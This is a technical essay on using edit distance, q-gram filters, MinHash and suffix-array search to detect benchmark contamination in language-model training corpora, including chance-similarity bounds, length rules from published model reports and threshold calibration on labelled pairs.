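A better algorithm might seem the obvious way out. The fastest exact algorithm that Backurs and Indyk cite takes time proportional to n²/log² n for two texts of length n, which is barely less than n². Nobody has found a strongly subquadratic one, meaning one with an exponent below 2, such as n^1.9. Backurs and Indyk explained why by linking edit distance to satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of N true-or-false variables meets every clause in a list. The link has three steps:

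- Split the variables into two halves and list all 2^(N/2) settings of each half. For every setting, write a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it doesn't.
- Look for a vector from each list such that no entry is 1 in both. Such a pair is called orthogonal, and the two settings together satisfy every clause.
- Turn each list into one long string, built so that the edit distance between the two strings is below a known value exactly when an orthogonal pair exists.

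The strings are not much longer than the lists, so a fast algorithm for edit distance would give a fast algorithm for satisfiability. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, calculates that an exponent of 1.9 for edit distance would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) rules out such a saving.

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic released algorithms that refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). In the blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) for n variables and clauses of any fixed length. Fortnow adds that the failure of a hypothesis doesn't make its consequences false. A fast algorithm for edit distance would yield one for satisfiability, but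 nobody has shown the reverse.

No strongly subquadratic algorithm for exact edit distance has followed. Such an algorithm would refute the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture, which says that finding an orthogonal pair of vectors takes essentially quadratic time. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, wrote in November that this conjecture was still open. Backurs and Indyk's theorem also covers formulas with clauses of unlimited length, which the new algorithms don't handle. The corresponding hypothesis for such formulas remains open, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Still, the Orthogonal Vectors conjecture is less reassuring than it would have been a year ago. Chukhin notes that another central conjecture of the field, on finding three numbers that sum to zero, was refuted in the same month.

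Abboud, Vassilevska Williams and colleagues (2015) gave another hardness result, with a stronger foundation, in *Simulating Branching Programs with Edit Distance and Friends*. They replaced lists of clauses with branching programs, which are layered graphs whose edges each test one variable. A branching program accepts an input if there is a path from start to finish along edges whose tests succeed. Branching programs can represent far more complex conditions than clauses can. A strongly subquadratic algorithm for edit distance or longest common subsequence would make it possible to find accepted inputs for very large branching programs much faster than by trying every input.

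This result very probably still holds. To use the October algorithms on a circuit or branching program, one must first translate it into clauses of fixed length, which usually adds a variable for every gate. A circuit with n inputs and n² gates becomes a formula with more than n² variables, and the new algorithms would take far longer on that formula than the 2^n steps needed to try every input. Some of Abboud and colleagues' conclusions don't depend on any hypothesis about satisfiability. For example, they proved that dividing the quadratic running time by about log^1000 n would already settle open questions about the limits of circuits. Zhou proposes another replacement hypothesis, about a special family of formulas whose clauses grow with the number of variables, and derives the same quadratic barrier for edit distance and longest common subsequence.

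Approximating edit distance has become much faster. Gorbachev reports that on 6 October OpenAI presented a randomised algorithm that finds Levenshtein distance to within a factor of 1 + ε in nearly linear time. With ε = 0.05, it could return 63 for a distance of 60, so pairs near a threshold would still need an exact calculation.

None of this changes the search for benchmark items much. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's satisfiability algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer's memory. More importantly, the quadratic barrier concerns pairs of long texts. Comparing a 300-character item with a passage of the same length requires filling only 90,601 cells. The search is slow because there are so many passages, so the practical remedy is to compute the distance for fewer of them.

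### Candidate filters and the q-gram lemma

A candidate filter is a cheap test that selects the few passages worth comparing in full. Ideally it never discards a passage that the threshold would flag. The q-gram lemma gives a filter with this guarantee. A q-gram is a run of q consecutive symbols, and a text of m symbols has m − q + 1 of them, counting overlaps. One edit can spoil at most q of these, because only q of them contain any given symbol. A passage within k edits of the item must therefore share at least

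m − q + 1 − kq

q-grams with it. A program can count shared q-grams from an index and skip every passage with too few.

The guarantee is useful only if the guaranteed number of shared q-grams is positive, which requires q to be less than (m + 1)/(k + 1). A looser threshold therefore requires shorter q-grams, and the filter removes fewer passages. For a 300-character item and a threshold of 0.95, k is 15 and q can be as large as 18. Few unrelated passages share an 18-character run with an item. At a threshold of 0.8, k is 60 and q can be at most 4, and four-character runs such as "the " occur almost everywhere.

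Using words as symbols helps because sharing four-word runs is a much stricter test than sharing four-character runs. For a 60-word item, a threshold of 0.8 allows 12 edits. If q is again 4, a passage within that limit must share at least 60 − 4 + 1 − (12 × 4) = 9 four-word runs with the item.

### How many changes hide a copy from an n-gram rule

We can use the same kind of counting to find what n-gram rules miss. If someone changes k of the L tokens in a copied item, the remaining L − k tokens form at most k + 1 unbroken runs. The longest run is at least as long as the average, so it has at least (L − k)/(k + 1) tokens.

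Seven evenly spaced changes in a 100-token passage are enough to hide a copy from a rule that requires 13 consecutive matching tokens. The changes leave eight runs of unchanged tokens, none longer than 12, so the rule misses the copy even though 93% of the tokens still match. Six changes are not enough, because they leave 94 tokens in at most seven runs, and at least one of those runs must have 14 tokens or more. In general, hiding a copy of L tokens from an n-token rule takes at least L/n changes, rounded down. For 100 tokens, that is 12 changes for an 8-token rule and two for a 50-token rule.

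Whether a 13-token rule misses a copy depends heavily on where the changes fall. Of the roughly 16 billion ways to choose which seven of 100 tokens to change, only 120 leave no unchanged run of 13. If the changes fall at random, the rule becomes more likely than not to miss the copy only when there are at least 24 of them. With 24 changes, the edit similarity in tokens is 0.76, so a threshold of 0.8 would miss the copy too. For items of this length, edit distance has a clear advantage only when the changes are spread out. This may partly explain why the approximate search in *SoftMatcha 2* found so few items that exact matching had missed.

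Shorter items are easier to hide. The table gives the chance that random changes to a 20-token item leave no run of 13.

| Changed tokens | Edit similarity in tokens | Chance that a 13-token rule misses the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 88% |

A threshold of 0.8 would flag all these copies. Real edits are not random. A person who rewords a question usually changes something in every sentence, so the edits are closer to the evenly spaced case.

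### Exact search in an index

A program can also use the counting argument to search quickly. If it cuts an item into k + 1 pieces, any passage within k edits of the item must contain at least one piece unchanged. The program can therefore search the corpus for exact matches to the pieces and compute the edit distance only around those matches. For a 300-character item, a threshold of 0.95 allows 15 edits, so the program cuts the item into 16 pieces of 18 or 19 characters.

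Exact lookups need an index of the corpus. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) used a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 43 halvings for 10^13 positions. It can also find every string that occurs more than once in a single pass through the list.

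Suffix arrays take up a lot of space. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier system in which the index was six times as large as the text. Their own search engine, infini-gram mini, uses an FM-index, which stores a compressed, rearranged version of the text with only a sample of the suffix array. The engine can reconstruct the rest of the array when needed. This index is 44% as large as the text. Building it for 46 terabytes of text took 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors, and Xu and colleagues estimate that 75 machines could have finished in 19 hours.

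Counting a string of up to ten characters took at most 0.4 seconds in any corpus tested. Counting a 1,000-character string took 8 seconds in one web crawl and 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline, which was split into more parts. At these speeds, looking up 16 short pieces should take seconds, compared with days for a full alignment. Fetching the surrounding text takes up to 2 seconds per match, so a piece made of stock wording, which has many matches, could still slow the search.

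Xu and colleagues didn't add an edit-distance step. They grade an item "dirty" if at least 80% of its substrings match, "suspicious" if at least 20% do, and "clean" otherwise, so a few small changes can change an item's grade. A 300-character item has 251 substrings of 50 characters. Changing one character near the middle alters 50 of them, so 80.1% still match. A second change at least 50 characters away lowers this to 60%, which makes the item suspicious. Five evenly spaced changes leave only one matching substring, and the item counts as clean although its edit similarity is 0.98. They checked one substring per word instead of one per character, but the proportions should be about the same.

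### MinHash followed by edit distance

MinHash is a filter for finding similar documents without comparing every pair. It estimates the Jaccard index of two documents, which is the number of n-grams they share divided by the number of distinct n-grams in either. A hash function gives each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. Every n-gram in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the kept numbers match only if both documents contain that n-gram. The probability of a match therefore equals the Jaccard index.

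The program repeats this with many hash functions and groups the resulting numbers into bands. Two documents become a candidate pair if all their numbers match in at least one band. The program finds matching bands with a lookup table, so it doesn't have to compare every pair of documents.

Lee and colleagues were among the first to combine this filter with edit distance for language-model data. They used 5-grams and 450 bands of 20 numbers, so a pair with Jaccard index s becomes a candidate with probability 1 − (1 − s^20)^450. They counted a candidate pair as duplicates if its edit similarity was above 0.8, with edit distance measured in tokens and divided by the length of the longer text.

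The filter can be much stricter than the threshold. If two texts of 100 tokens differ by a few substitutions, each at least five tokens from the next, then each substitution changes five of the 96 5-grams in each text.

| Substitutions | Edit similarity | Jaccard index | Chance of becoming a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.81 | over 99% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 9% |
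| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1% |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.01% |

Pairs with scattered changes almost never reach the second test unless their edit similarity is about 0.97 or higher, so lowering the 0.8 threshold would find hardly any more of them. Reports of an edit-distance threshold should therefore include the filter's settings.

Lee and colleagues searched for duplicates within training sets and between training and validation sets, but did not study benchmark contamination. They found that 4.6% of the validation documents in C4, a large web corpus, had near-duplicates in the training data, as did 14.35% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. A separate search for verbatim matches of 50 tokens found them in 77% of the C4 training documents that the near-duplicate method removed.

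Their most relevant result for benchmark items comes from LM1B, a set of single news sentences averaging 32 tokens. The near-duplicate method matched 4.92% of its validation sentences to the training data. The exact search marked only 0.019% of the validation tokens, mainly because 90% of the sentences are shorter than the search's 50-token minimum and could not match even if copied whole.

MinHash has the same problem with long documents as edit distance. A 60-word item has 56 5-grams. If a 1,000-word page quotes it in full, the Jaccard index is 56/996, or about 0.06. To find a benchmark item, a developer would have to apply MinHash to passages of roughly the same length.

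Tokpanov, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Zyda*, used edit distance to check a MinHash filter. Zyda is a training corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens merged from several public datasets, which had many documents in common. Tokpanov and colleagues removed duplicates with 13-grams of words and a target Jaccard index of 0.4. They calculated that 5.4% of the flagged pairs would be false positives. They then sampled 4.8 million flagged pairs and found that 3.1% were false positives when judged by edit similarity, also with a cut-off of 0.4. (They define edit similarity as the distance divided by the longer length, but their results make sense only if it is 1 minus that ratio.)

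A lower rate is expected, since scattered changes reduce the Jaccard index far more than the edit similarity. Three separate substitutions in 100 words leave an edit similarity of 0.97 but a 13-gram Jaccard index of only 0.39. A false positive in this check is a pair whose similarity is below 0.4, so the other 96.9% need not be copies in any stricter sense. The sample contained only flagged pairs, so it can't be used to estimate how many duplicates the filter missed.

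### Edit distance applied to code benchmarks

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two open training corpora, the Pile and the Stack, for code similar to the reference solutions of HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. They scored how closely the text of each match resembled the solution using Levenshtein similarity, which is based on edit distance. They also used a plagiarism detector that compares the structure of programs, because renaming every variable can require many character edits but leaves the structure intact.

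The study found substantial overlap between the benchmarks and both corpora, and models did significantly better on problems whose solutions resembled code in their training data. Contamination is one possible reason. Another is that easy problems tend to have short, conventional solutions, which programmers write independently and which a model could produce without having seen the benchmark. For example, a two-line function that reverses a string will have close matches in any large collection of code.

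## Chance similarity and item length

Some of the similarity between two texts is accidental. "How many are left" and "Who wrote Hamlet" are unrelated, but in lower case they share a common subsequence of nine characters, "howre let". The texts are 17 and 16 characters long, so their similarity is 0.55 when calculated as one minus the LCS distance divided by the summed lengths. It is 0.29 when calculated as one minus the Levenshtein distance (12 edits) divided by the longer length. A useful threshold must be well above the scores of unrelated texts, and short items need a larger gap than long ones.

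### The Chvátal–Sankoff constants

In the 1970s Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff studied the longest common subsequence of two random strings, partly to learn how long a common subsequence must be before it is unlikely to be due to chance. Suppose both strings have n symbols, each drawn independently and with equal probability from an alphabet of k symbols. As n grows, the average length of their longest common subsequence, divided by n, approaches a fixed number called the Chvátal–Sankoff constant for k.

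The average share also cannot exceed the constant at any length. If we join two pairs of random strings end to end, we can join their common subsequences too, so doubling the length cannot lower the average share.

Nobody knows the exact value of the Chvátal-Sankoff constant for any alphabet of two or more symbols. For two symbols, *Expected Length of the Longest Common Subsequence of Multiple Strings* (2025) gives Chvátal and Sankoff's proven range as 0.698 to 0.867. The range is now much narrower. *Improved Lower Bounds on the Expected Length of Longest Common Subsequences* (Heineman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) raised the lower limit to 0.793. The best upper limit it cites is 0.826, and simulations suggest a value near 0.812.

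*Computable Bounds and Monte Carlo Estimates of the Expected Edit Distance* (Bilardi and Schimd, 2022) uses simulated strings to estimate the corresponding limits for Levenshtein distance. The table converts its 99.9% confidence intervals to similarities.

| Symbols in the alphabet | Longest common subsequence as a share of length | Levenshtein similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.81 | 0.71 to 0.74 |
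| 4 | about 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.42 to 0.60 | 0.31 to 0.33 |
| 16 | at most 0.48 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 32 | at most 0.37 | 0.10 to 0.13 |

The upper limits for 8, 16 and 32 symbols come from solving an inequality in *Optimal alignments of longest common subsequences and their path properties* (2014). A simpler version of it needs only a count. Two strings have a common subsequence of ℓ symbols if they agree at some choice of ℓ positions in each. Let C(n, ℓ) be the number of ways to choose ℓ positions out of n, and let p be the probability that two random symbols match. There are C(n, ℓ)² choices in all, and any one of them agrees with probability p^ℓ. The chance of a common subsequence of that length is therefore at most

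C(n, ℓ)² × p^ℓ.

For long strings, this product drops from enormous to negligible around a certain share of n, and that share is an upper bound on the constant. The full inequality gives an upper bound of 0.40 for 26 equally frequent letters. Heineman and colleagues cite a proof that the constant approaches 2/√k as the alphabet size k grows, so quadrupling a very large alphabet roughly halves the chance similarity.

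Because some English letters are more common than others, two characters drawn at random from English text, counting spaces, match about 1 time in 13. With p = 1/13, the simple count gives a ceiling of 0.54. When the symbols are words, two drawn at random match about 1 time in 100, which gives a ceiling of 0.24. Both ceilings are only a guide to real sentences, because they are calculated as if each symbol were independent of its neighbours. A developer can get a better figure by pairing a few thousand benchmark items with unrelated corpus passages of the same length, cleaning both texts as in the real search, and averaging the similarities.

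### A threshold of 0.75 under the two distances

For strings of equal length, dividing LCS distance by the summed lengths gives the same similarity as dividing the length of the longest common subsequence by the longer length, so the second column of the table applies to both. Long random strings of two symbols have an average similarity of 0.81 on this measure, so a threshold of 0.75 would flag most pairs. For Levenshtein similarity, the chance level for such strings is just below 0.75.

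With four symbols, a similarity of 0.75 is above chance under both distances, but further above it under Levenshtein than under LCS. Random strings have a Levenshtein similarity of about 0.50, so 0.75 is halfway from chance to a perfect match. Their LCS similarity is about 0.65, so 0.75 is 28% of the way. English has more symbols and lower chance levels, but the two distances still differ. Its match rate of 1 in 13 falls between the rows for 8 and 16 symbols, where random strings have a Levenshtein similarity of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The LCS ceiling for English is 0.54.

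Two texts of 100 characters with an LCS similarity of 0.75 have an LCS distance of 50. Their Levenshtein distance can be from 25 to 50, so their Levenshtein similarity is between 0.50 and 0.75. A developer who switches from Levenshtein to LCS distance should therefore raise the similarity threshold.

### A safety margin that shrinks with length

The constants describe an average, but a search through a corpus turns up the most extreme pairs. McDiarmid's inequality, which Bilardi and Schimd use to judge the precision of their simulations, bounds the probability that the edit distance between two random strings is far from the average. For any quantity calculated from independent variables, if changing variable i alone can change the quantity by at most c_i, the probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/S), where S is the sum of the squares of the c_i.

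Two strings of length N have 2N symbols between them. Changing one symbol changes the length of the longest common subsequence by at most 1, so S = 2N. If the longest common subsequence exceeds its average share of the length by e, its length exceeds the mean by t = eN. The chance of this is at most

exp(−2e²N²/2N) = exp(−e²N).

Levenshtein distance also changes by at most 1 when one symbol changes, so the same limit applies to it.

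Now suppose a program makes M comparisons. The chance that at least one of them strays by e or more is at most M × exp(−e²N), whether or not the comparisons are independent of one another. If α is the accepted chance of any false match, setting this product equal to α and solving for e gives the safety margin:

e = √(ln(M/α)/N).

Comparing 10,000 benchmark items with 100 million passages takes M = 10^12 comparisons. With α = 0.01, ln(M/α) is 32.2, and the margin is 0.57 for texts of 100 characters and 0.18 for texts of 1,000. The margin depends much less on the number of comparisons than on the length of the texts. Even 10^17 comparisons would raise the margins only to 0.66 and 0.21. M has to include the pairs that a candidate filter discards, because the filter keeps the most similar pairs.

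Adding the margin to the English ceiling of 0.54 gives an LCS threshold of 0.72 for 1,000 characters. For 100 characters the sum is 1.11, so even an exact copy, which scores 1, would fall below the threshold. McDiarmid's inequality is too cautious here because it ignores how rarely symbols match. The count of positions takes this into account and gives usable thresholds at both lengths. The table uses p = 1/13 and the same M and α.

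| Length in characters | Margin | Threshold from the margin | Threshold from the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | none | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

### Repeated words and phrases

Real text violates the independence assumption behind both calculations, because its characters form words and its words form phrases. Treating a text as a series of independent blocks of b characters roughly allows for this. Two texts of length N then have 2N/b blocks in total, and changing one block can change the length of the longest common subsequence by up to b. S is therefore (2N/b) × b² = 2Nb, so the margin grows by a factor of √b. For texts of 1,000 characters, the margin rises from 0.18 to 0.40 with blocks of five characters, and to 0.90 with blocks of 25, about the length of a short phrase. The average similarity also rises, because a repeated word matches as a whole.

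Some phrases are so common that models of chance similarity don't account for them. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a language model, describes a filter that tries to ignore 13-word runs found often in Wikipedia and the training set. Its examples include answer options that list the combinations of "true" and "false". Exams share such runs because exam writers all use the same conventions, whereas two exams would almost never share one if words were independent.

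When the filter finds no 13-word match, it counts the 7-word runs that the two texts share and divides by the number of runs in whichever text has fewer. A short training text made up mostly of a common phrase can therefore score high against a much longer benchmark item that contains it.

### Length rules in use

Most published length rules come from n-gram overlap or exact matching. Decon, whose scoring is described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), has some of the most detailed rules. It splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, for some benchmarks, a passage. The question's score is the share of its distinct n-grams, weighted by rarity (inverse document frequency), that also occur in the matching stretch of training text.

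Ettinger and colleagues state that short texts need stronger matches, but the formula they print does the opposite. It leaves the scores of matches up to 20 tokens long unchanged and reduces the scores of longer matches, reaching a 20% reduction at 50 tokens and above. The settings are named "perfect match decay", which suggests that the numbers were meant to set the required score. On that reading, a question of up to 20 tokens has to match completely, one of 35 tokens needs a score of 0.9, and one of 50 or more needs 0.8.

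Decon also scales down the total score of short items unless they match perfectly, and it gives the answer more weight when the question is short. For an item with a question and an answer, the question's weight is normally 0.75 and the answer's is 0.25. A question with only ten distinct n-grams keeps three quarters of its weight, so the weights become 0.56 and 0.44. The answer also has to appear near the question, which is a sensible safeguard because a short question that matches by accident is unlikely to have the right answer next to it.

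*K2-Horizon* lengthened decon's n-grams from 5 tokens to 8. Changing one token in the middle of a 50-token question breaks 8 of its 43 8-grams. If all n-grams have equal weight, the question's score falls to 0.81, compared with 0.89 for 5-grams, although its token-level edit similarity is 0.98. An exact match on the answer would raise the 8-gram total to 0.86, just above the 0.85 cut-off.

Most matches under this rule were nearly identical to a benchmark item. Of the 197,149 matches that the K2-Horizon developers removed, about 172,000 scored 0.95 or higher. Lightly edited copies may be rare in their corpus, or the rule may miss most of them. We can't tell which from the counts alone. The developers scanned their data against 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results.

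In *daVinci-Prover*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) set a minimum length instead. They trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. Their filter removes comments and proofs from each theorem, replaces its name with a neutral one, and looks for exact matches among the benchmark theorems. A match counts automatically if the remaining statement has at least 20 tokens and 80 characters. Shorter ones count automatically only if the original statements are identical byte for byte or a record links the example to the benchmark. For problems in ordinary language, the whole statement has to match and contain at least 12 content tokens. A person reviews approximate matches.

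This filter confirmed overlaps for 29 of 2,137 benchmark problems, including 16 of the 244 olympiad problems in miniF2F. The count leaves out approximate matches, so the true number may be higher. The minimum length makes sense for theorems because many short statements are standard facts that appear in textbooks.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted test items and other texts into models' training data a known number of times to study memorisation. Any copies already in the data would have made those counts wrong. For texts of 11 to 40 tokens, they removed training documents that contained the whole text. For longer texts, they searched for runs half as long as the text, starting a new run every quarter of its length. Test items are often very short, and removing every document that matched one could have discarded too much data, so they took the unusual option of dropping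 a test item if it appeared verbatim in the corpus.

Wei and colleagues removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total, and a manual check found few mistakes. The half-length rule is weak against edited copies because two well-placed changes are enough to hide a 100-token text. A developer who reports results on a standard benchmark can't drop items as freely as they did, but can report a second score that excludes the short items that match.

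The reports on Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, describe a rule that removes a training text if its longest common subsequence with a test item reaches both a minimum length and a set share of the shorter text. With example values of 13 tokens and 60%, an item with fewer than 13 tokens can never match, an item with exactly 13 has to match in full, and one with 16 needs 81% of its tokens. The required share keeps falling as items get longer, until the 60% condition becomes the stricter one at 22 tokens.

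This kind of rule works only if the two texts have similar lengths, because a long document can contain a short item's tokens or characters in the right order by chance. The table compares what the rules require of the matching text.

| Item length in tokens | Ettinger and colleagues, as a required n-gram score | Wei and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues, Lean theorems | Common subsequence of 13 tokens and 60% |
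|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | Whole item; drop the item | No automatic match | No match possible |
| 20 | 1.0 | Whole item | Whole statement | 13 tokens |
| 35 | 0.9 | Whole item | Whole statement | 21 tokens |
| 100 | 0.8 | Unbroken run of 50 tokens | Whole statement | 60 tokens |

### A worked rule for 60 and 600 characters

The count of positions also gives a length rule for edit distance. Counting in words is safer than counting in characters, because treating each word as one symbol removes the dependence between its letters. At six characters per word, including the space, a 60-character item has 10 words and a 600-character item has 100. With p = 1/100, and M = 10^12 and α = 0.01 as before, C(n, ℓ)² × p^ℓ must be at most 10^−14.

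Multiplying the same expression by 10^12 gives an upper limit on the expected number of accidental matches. For the 10-word item:

| Words in common, in the same order | Accidental matches expected in 10^12 comparisons |
|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | at most 144 |
| 8 of 10 | at most 0.2 |
| 9 of 10 | at most 0.0001 |

The short item must therefore match on 9 of its 10 words, while the long one must match on only 34 of its 100. If benchmark questions reuse vocabulary so heavily that two random words match 1 time in 50, the requirements rise to all 10 words and 42 of 100.

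Levenshtein similarity over the longer length is never higher than the common subsequence's share of that length, so the same thresholds are also safe for Levenshtein similarity. A reasonable rule is to use 0.8 or the limit from the count, whichever is higher. That gives 0.9 for the 60-character item, which allows one changed word, and 0.8 for the 600-character item, which allows 20 changed words. With p = 1/100, a threshold of 0.8 is strict enough to guard against chance matches for every item of 11 words or more. Items of fewer than seven words don't meet the condition even when they match exactly.

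The rule protects only against chance matches. "Which country in South America has the largest rail network?" has 60 characters and 10 words. Replacing "rail" with "road" gives a similarity of 0.9, so the rule flags the pair, although the new question may have a different answer. For items this short, it makes sense to also require that the answer appear nearby, as decon does, or to have someone read the match. The stricter threshold also misses a copy with two words replaced by synonyms, because its similarity is only 0.8.

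For the 600-character item, a threshold well below 0.8 would be enough to exclude chance matches. But a much lower threshold could also flag the many questions in a corpus that resemble the item because they share its subject or template.

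## Calibrating a threshold on labelled pairs and on scores

The calculation for chance matches gives a lower limit for the threshold. The best value above that limit depends on how heavily people edit the copies in a real corpus and how closely texts that aren't copies resemble the benchmark. A developer can measure both by labelling a sample of pairs and counting the errors at each threshold. Without labels, the developer can instead check whether a trained model scores higher on the items that a threshold flags.

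### Steps for labelled pairs

Calibration on labelled pairs takes six steps:

1. Write down what counts as contamination, and in particular whether template variants do.
2. Collect pairs of benchmark items and training texts, including copies, unrelated texts and plenty of close calls.
3. Have two people label every pair without seeing its similarity score.
4. Set some of the pairs aside for testing.
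5. On the remaining pairs, count the misses and the false positives at each threshold and plot both against the threshold.
6. Choose the threshold by the cost of each kind of error, then count the errors once on the pairs set aside.

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, used a similar design to judge removal rules for sixteen open collections of mathematics problems, totalling 1,673,514 training items. The rules used exact matching, n-grams and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning). None used edit distance, but the design would suit it equally well.

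A random sample of pairs would contain almost no contamination, so Xin started from 21,796 candidate pairs that a loose filter had selected. Xin grouped the candidates by collection, benchmark, similarity score and the rules that flagged them, then sampled up to two pairs from each group, 594 in total. Xin weighted each pair by the number of candidates it represented, so that rare kinds of pair would not have far too much influence on the error rates. The resulting recall applies only to copies that the filter found. A developer can partly fill this gap by adding to the sample some copies whose edits are known.

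Two reviewers gave each pair one of six labels, including ones for the same problem reworded, the same template with different numbers, and uncertain cases. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs, and a third pass settled the rest. Labels this detailed let a developer change the definition of contamination later without relabelling the pairs.

Xin reserved 40% of the benchmark questions and three whole collections for testing, because a random split of the pairs could put the same benchmark item in both the tuning and test sets and make the test unfair. Xin also dropped any tuning pair whose training text closely resembled one in the test set. This left 448 pairs for tuning and 146 for testing.

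Xin also fixed the rule for choosing an embedding-similarity threshold before anyone labelled a pair. The rule was to take the lowest of five values, from 0.80 to 0.98, at which at least 90% of the flagged tuning pairs were contamination, counting uncertain pairs as errors. The best value reached only 21%. Xin reported that none had qualified and kept the 90% target. Edit-distance thresholds could also all miss their target, and the sensible response would then be to add a second check.

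The test pairs also showed that precision carries over poorly from one collection to another. One of Xin's n-gram rules flagged a pair if the texts shared at least half of the 13-grams or had an estimated Jaccard index of at least 0.7. Its precision was 18% on the tuning pairs and 70% on the test pairs, partly because contaminated pairs made up about 4% of the tuning candidates and 11% of the test candidates. The rule also flagged 5.6% of the clean pairs in the tuning set but only 1.7% in the test set. Xin hadn't tuned this rule on either set, so overfitting can't explain the difference in precision.

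### Hard negatives

Clean pairs chosen at random make almost any threshold look safe. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. In this study of company names, the task was to decide whether a supplier belonged to a given parent company. Gupta tested each method on three kinds of unrelated pair: random pairs, pairs that shared a search key (which a candidate filter would therefore let through), and pairs whose names shared a distinctive word. Gupta set the thresholds on a validation set and applied them unchanged to the test set.

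| Unrelated pairs | Character sequence ratio | Character 3-grams | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sharing a search key | 1.7% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Sharing a distinctive word | 1.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% |

The numbers are false-positive rates. Gupta uses the character sequence ratio in place of edit distance, and even with this fairly strict method, all the false positives were pairs that had something in common. Company names are much shorter than most benchmark items, so the exact rates won't apply to benchmarks. But a search through a training corpus also mostly compares pairs that a filter has selected because they resemble each other, so an error rate measured on random pairs will be too low.

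Text that predates a benchmark is a good source of hard negatives. Xin's benchmarks include the 2026 AIME problems, which appeared after most of the sixteen collections had been built. If one of those problems closely matches text in an older collection, that text can't have been copied from the benchmark. A developer can therefore label the match as clean without reading it, unless the problem's writer took it from an older source. This method therefore suits newly written questions better than questions collected from the web.

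Negatives can also be too easy if an incidental feature distinguishes them from the true pairs. In an early version of Gupta's dataset, each true pair joined a subsidiary to its parent, while each false pair joined two subsidiaries. Parent companies often have no address in the contract records, so a model could separate the two groups by checking whether both companies had one. It scored 88 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall for the hardest pairs without learning anything about ownership. A set of benchmark pairs would have a similar flaw if all the copies contained LaTeX and all the clean questions were plain text.

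### Weighing a miss against a wrong removal

The error counts alone don't determine a threshold. Let M(t) be the number of contaminated samples missed at threshold t, and let F(t) be the number of clean samples flagged. If one miss costs as much as c wrong removals, the best threshold is the one that minimises

c × M(t) + F(t).

Both counts should be for the whole corpus, because the labelled set usually has a much larger share of contaminated samples. The table uses invented counts for a corpus of one million samples, 100 of them contaminated.

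| Threshold | Copies missed | Clean samples flagged | Cost if c = 10 | Cost if c = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 5 | 405 | 40,005 |
| 0.90 | 25 | 20 | 270 | 25,020 |
| 0.85 | 15 | 100 | 250 | 15,100 |
| 0.80 | 12 | 600 | 720 | 12,600 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 4,000 | 4,070 | 11,000 |
| 0.70 | 5 | 20,000 | 20,050 | 25,000 |

The best threshold is 0.85 if missing a contaminated sample is 10 times as bad as removing a clean one, and 0.75 if it is 1,000 times as bad. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 catches five more contaminated samples but removes 3,400 more clean ones, or 680 for each contaminated sample caught. This is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 680 times as bad as a wrong removal. Only 93 of the 4,093 samples flagged at 0.75 are contaminated, so the best threshold can have very low precision.

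The value of c depends on the benchmark and on the purpose of the search. A missed copy can skew an AIME score far more than a GSM8K score, because each of the 30 problems in a year's AIME set is worth 3.3 percentage points, while each of the 1,319 GSM8K test questions is worth less than 0.1. Wrong removals matter little in a large web corpus and more in a small, expensive dataset. If the goal is only to measure contamination, a false positive removes no data, but it distorts the estimate.

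The *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026), which describes an open-weight language model, gives two cut-offs for duplicates among post-training tasks. The team treated two samples as duplicates if their Jaccard index was at least 0.95, but lowered the cut-off to 0.80 if either sample belonged to an evaluation, to catch a wider range of possible contamination. The lower cut-off makes sense because a copy of a test task can invalidate a result, while an extra copy of a training task wastes some computation. The report gives no error rates for either cut-off.

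These thresholds are on shared character 7-grams and are much stricter than the same numbers would be for edit similarity. A 300-character text has 294 7-grams, and one substitution away from the ends changes seven of them. If the 7-grams are all different and the substitutions are well apart, one substitution gives a Jaccard index of 287/301, or 0.953, and a second lowers it to 0.91. The 0.95 cut-off therefore allows only one substitution. The 0.80 cut-off allows four, which corresponds to a Levenshtein similarity of 0.987 when normalised by the longer text's length.

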